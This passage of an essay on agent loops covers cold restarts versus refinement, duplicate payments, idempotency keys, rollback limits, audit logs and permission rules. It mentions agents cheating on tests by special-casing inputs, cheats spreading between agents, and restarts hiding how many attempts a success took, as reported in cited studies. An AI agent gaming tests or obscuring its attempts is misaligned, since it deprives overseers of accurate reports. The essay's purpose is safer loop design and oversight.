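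Huntley was using the loop to build a new programming language, which is evidence that fresh contexts can produce a large program when a person watches and adjusts the prompt. But Huntley didn't build the same language in one long session for comparison, so we can't tell whether the fresh contexts were the reason it worked. In Anthropic's demonstration, a system with a planner, a builder and a separate evaluator produced a playable game from a one-sentence request, while a single agent's game didn't respond to input. This doesn't show that restarting helps either, because the system ran as one continuous session without resets. The comparison also used only one build of each, and the system cost over 20 times as much. Developers are also more likely to write about loops that worked than about those they abandoned.

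### Why a fresh context is not a fresh world

A cold restart resets the agent's files, but it can't undo sent emails, payments, changes to a live database or published software packages. The new attempt starts with these effects still in place but no information about them.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for €400. It sends a payment request to the bank, but the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may be waiting in a queue. The agent checks the account history, finds no payment and sends the request again. If the first request was in the queue, the bank will process both and the supplier will receive €800.

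Checking whether an action went through before retrying it doesn't remove the risk of doing it twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves that an agent can't tell a request that never arrived from one that will take effect late until the late one goes through. Even a completed action can be invisible for a while. In the paper's simulated mail service, sent messages take 120 seconds to show up in a search, so an agent that checks after 30 seconds finds nothing and may send the message again.

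A cold restart makes the mistake more likely because the agent sees only an unpaid invoice. An agent that refines still has the timeout in its context, which gives it a reason to check.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the service acts only once on requests with the same key. If both payment requests carry the key "invoice-1047", the bank ignores the second to arrive. The agent can therefore repeat the request until the bank acknowledges it, and the payment takes effect exactly once.

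This works only if the new attempt uses the old key. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint tends to generate a new key, so the bank treats the repeated transfer as a new one. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this. The program that runs the loop should create the key from something fixed, such as the invoice number, and store it outside the context. Compaction can also lose a key, since a summary may drop exact names.

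Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting a customer's address twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding €10 of credit twice adds €20. Huntley prompts the agent to raise the version number by one and push the code to a remote repository once the tests pass, so a repeated iteration could publish a second version of the same work. Setting the number to a specific value would be safer. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends Codex's /goal command for uses including "deployment retry loops", where each retry may change a live system.

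### What rollback can and can't restore

Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every user prompt and lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic documents several changes that restoring doesn't undo:

- changes made by shell commands, such as a command that moves or deletes a file
- most edits by subagents, which are helper agents with their own contexts
- most edits made by hand or by another session
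- edits to linked files, where one file appears under several names or locations

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history. Rollback can also fail. In the forum post *Revert changes not actually reverting*, a Cursor user reports that reverting left both the code and the plan file unchanged. This is only one report, but comparing the files with a known Git version before a new attempt takes little time. A new container, an isolated environment built from a fixed recipe, is a more thorough reset.

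Resetting an agent's local state does not undo its effects on other systems. One option is compensation, a second action that reverses the first, such as a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that pairs each tool with an operation that reverses its effects. But not every action has such an operation, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged.

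Holding actions back until the work has passed its checks avoids having to reverse them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a group of actions as one transaction. If the transaction succeeds, the system releases the waiting actions. If it fails, the system discards them and compensates for reversible ones that have already taken effect. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, the system recovered more cleanly and released no irreversible action early, provided the action had been classified correctly. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) reports that a similar design reduced failures involving irreversible actions, with modest increases in approvals and delay.

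Holding actions back also helps with restarts, because an abandoned attempt changes little and the next one starts from nearly the same state. But some actions can't be held back, such as when an agent needs a booking number to continue and has to make the booking first.

| Action | What survives a restart | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file with a shell command | The changed file, even after a rewind | A known Git version or a new container |
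| Paying an invoice | The payment | The same key in every attempt |
| Sending an email | The message in someone's inbox | Holding it until the work passes its checks |
| Changing a database | The new values | Setting values instead of adding to them |
| Publishing a package | Copies that people have downloaded | Publishing only after final approval |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It recommends recording irreversible actions and their results, so that if an agent is rolled back and repeats a payment step, for example, the system returns the recorded result instead of sending a new payment request.

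### What a reviewer can see

Refining leaves one long record, so a reviewer can see, for example, that a test failed at step 40 and the agent edited it at step 43, and can judge the edit in light of the failure. But few people will read several hundred steps closely.

Each record from a restarted loop is shorter and easier to read, but the last one, read alone, can make a success on the fifth attempt look like a success on the first. The number of attempts matters when the checker is imperfect. In Rao and colleagues' mathematics study, accepted solutions were less reliable the more attempts the model had needed.

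Discarded attempts may also contain warnings. Suppose an agent stops its first attempt and reports that a test contradicts the specification. If it restarts without that report, it may pass the test by writing code that treats the test's input as a special case. Someone who reads only the passing attempt sees a strange line of code with no explanation.

Notes that carry over create the opposite problem, because a false line in AGENT.md affects every later pass. In a Ralph loop, the agent writes that file itself. Huntley warns the agent in his prompt that the plan may be incorrect.

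Restarts harm oversight mostly by discarding records, which a loop can avoid by keeping them outside the model's context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores every event of a session in such a log. The service can add to the log but not rewrite it, and the log survives if the program running the agent crashes. A new attempt can then start with an empty context while a reviewer still has the full history of the old one.

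### Rules for a loop that restarts

A loop needs one budget for all attempts together. A limit of 100 steps per attempt doesn't cap the total if the loop can keep starting new attempts. The budget should cover money spent and messages sent as well as tokens, and the program should enforce it. For Claude Code's /goal, Anthropic suggests writing a limit such as 20 turns into the condition, but a model then judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. Resuming a session also resets the displayed counts of turns, time and tokens. A Stop hook, a script that keeps the agent working until a check passes, has a firmer limit because Claude Code overrides it after it has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row.

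Stroebl and colleagues tested part of this rule and found that a low limit on attempts was best when faulty programs did enough harm. The recommendations to enforce the limit in the program and to count messages and money are based on reasoning rather than tests.

The final result should come with the number of attempts and a link to the complete log. Rao and colleagues' figures suggest that reviewers can use the number to judge how much to trust an accepted answer, but nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers who see it catch more errors. The log should include the agent's evidence. The model that judges a /goal condition can't run commands or read files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises asking for the command and its output instead of a statement that the tests passed.

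An agent shouldn't get wider permissions because an attempt failed, though this rule is based on reasoning and hasn't been tested. A blocked command can look like the obstacle when the real fault is elsewhere, and repeated failure can contribute to cheating, so right after several failures is a bad time to give an agent more access. A loop that widens permissions automatically also rewards failure with access that nobody approved. OpenAI recommends tight permissions by default and looser ones only for trusted code or once the need is clear. If an attempt needs more access, a person can grant it after reading the log.

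*Always-On Agents* warns that restoring an old state may bring back a permission that someone has since withdrawn. Each attempt should therefore look up its current permissions instead of copying them from the previous attempt. In Anthropic's hosted service, passwords and access tokens stay outside the environment where the agent's code runs, so a new attempt can't find them among the old one's files.

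Someone should review what one attempt passes to the next. Hu and colleagues showed that programs containing a cheat can spread it to other agents, and the puzzle agents' accounts of their failures contained wrong diagnoses. In the trial of saved edits, the researchers warned the agent making the new attempt that the old work might be wrong, but they didn't measure how much the warning helped. Human review of notes is untested, but it should be easier if the notes are short and separate test results from guesses. A second model can also review the work in a fresh context. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the instructions should limit the reviewer to faults that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

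Finally, the loop should hand over to a person when repeated failures suggest that the task itself is flawed. Huntley noticed only after a month that the specification for the new language defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, a problem that restarting could not have fixed.

Fresh attempts give better evidence of a faulty task than refinements do. Suppose 10 percent of tasks are impossible as written, and a fresh attempt at any other task succeeds with probability 0.6. After three failed cold restarts in a row, the chance that the task is impossible is

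0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4³) ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose the second and third attempts are refinements that anchoring limits to a 0.2 chance of success. Three failures then give

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.30.

The refinements may all have failed because they built on the same bad first attempt, so their failures are weaker evidence about the task. The numbers are invented, but they support trying at least one cold restart before asking a person, as long as the attempts have no lasting side effects.

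Current tools offer some ways to hand a failing task back to the user. Claude Code ends a /goal run if the judging model decides the condition is impossible, and returns control to the user if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. OpenAI advises users to state in advance what should make Codex pause. In the forum post *Ralph Wiggum is bad and Anthropic should fix it*, the model Claude Fable 5 tried /goal at the author's request and suggested ending every unattended goal with "or document why it isn't achievable".

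Of the five rules, this one has the most direct experimental support. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the option to stop and ask for help greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The number of failures that should trigger a handover and the content of the handover are still matters of judgement, but the person will at least need to know what each attempt tried, which outside actions it completed, and which remain unconfirmed. If a payment request has timed out, the person should check with the bank before anyone restarts the agent.
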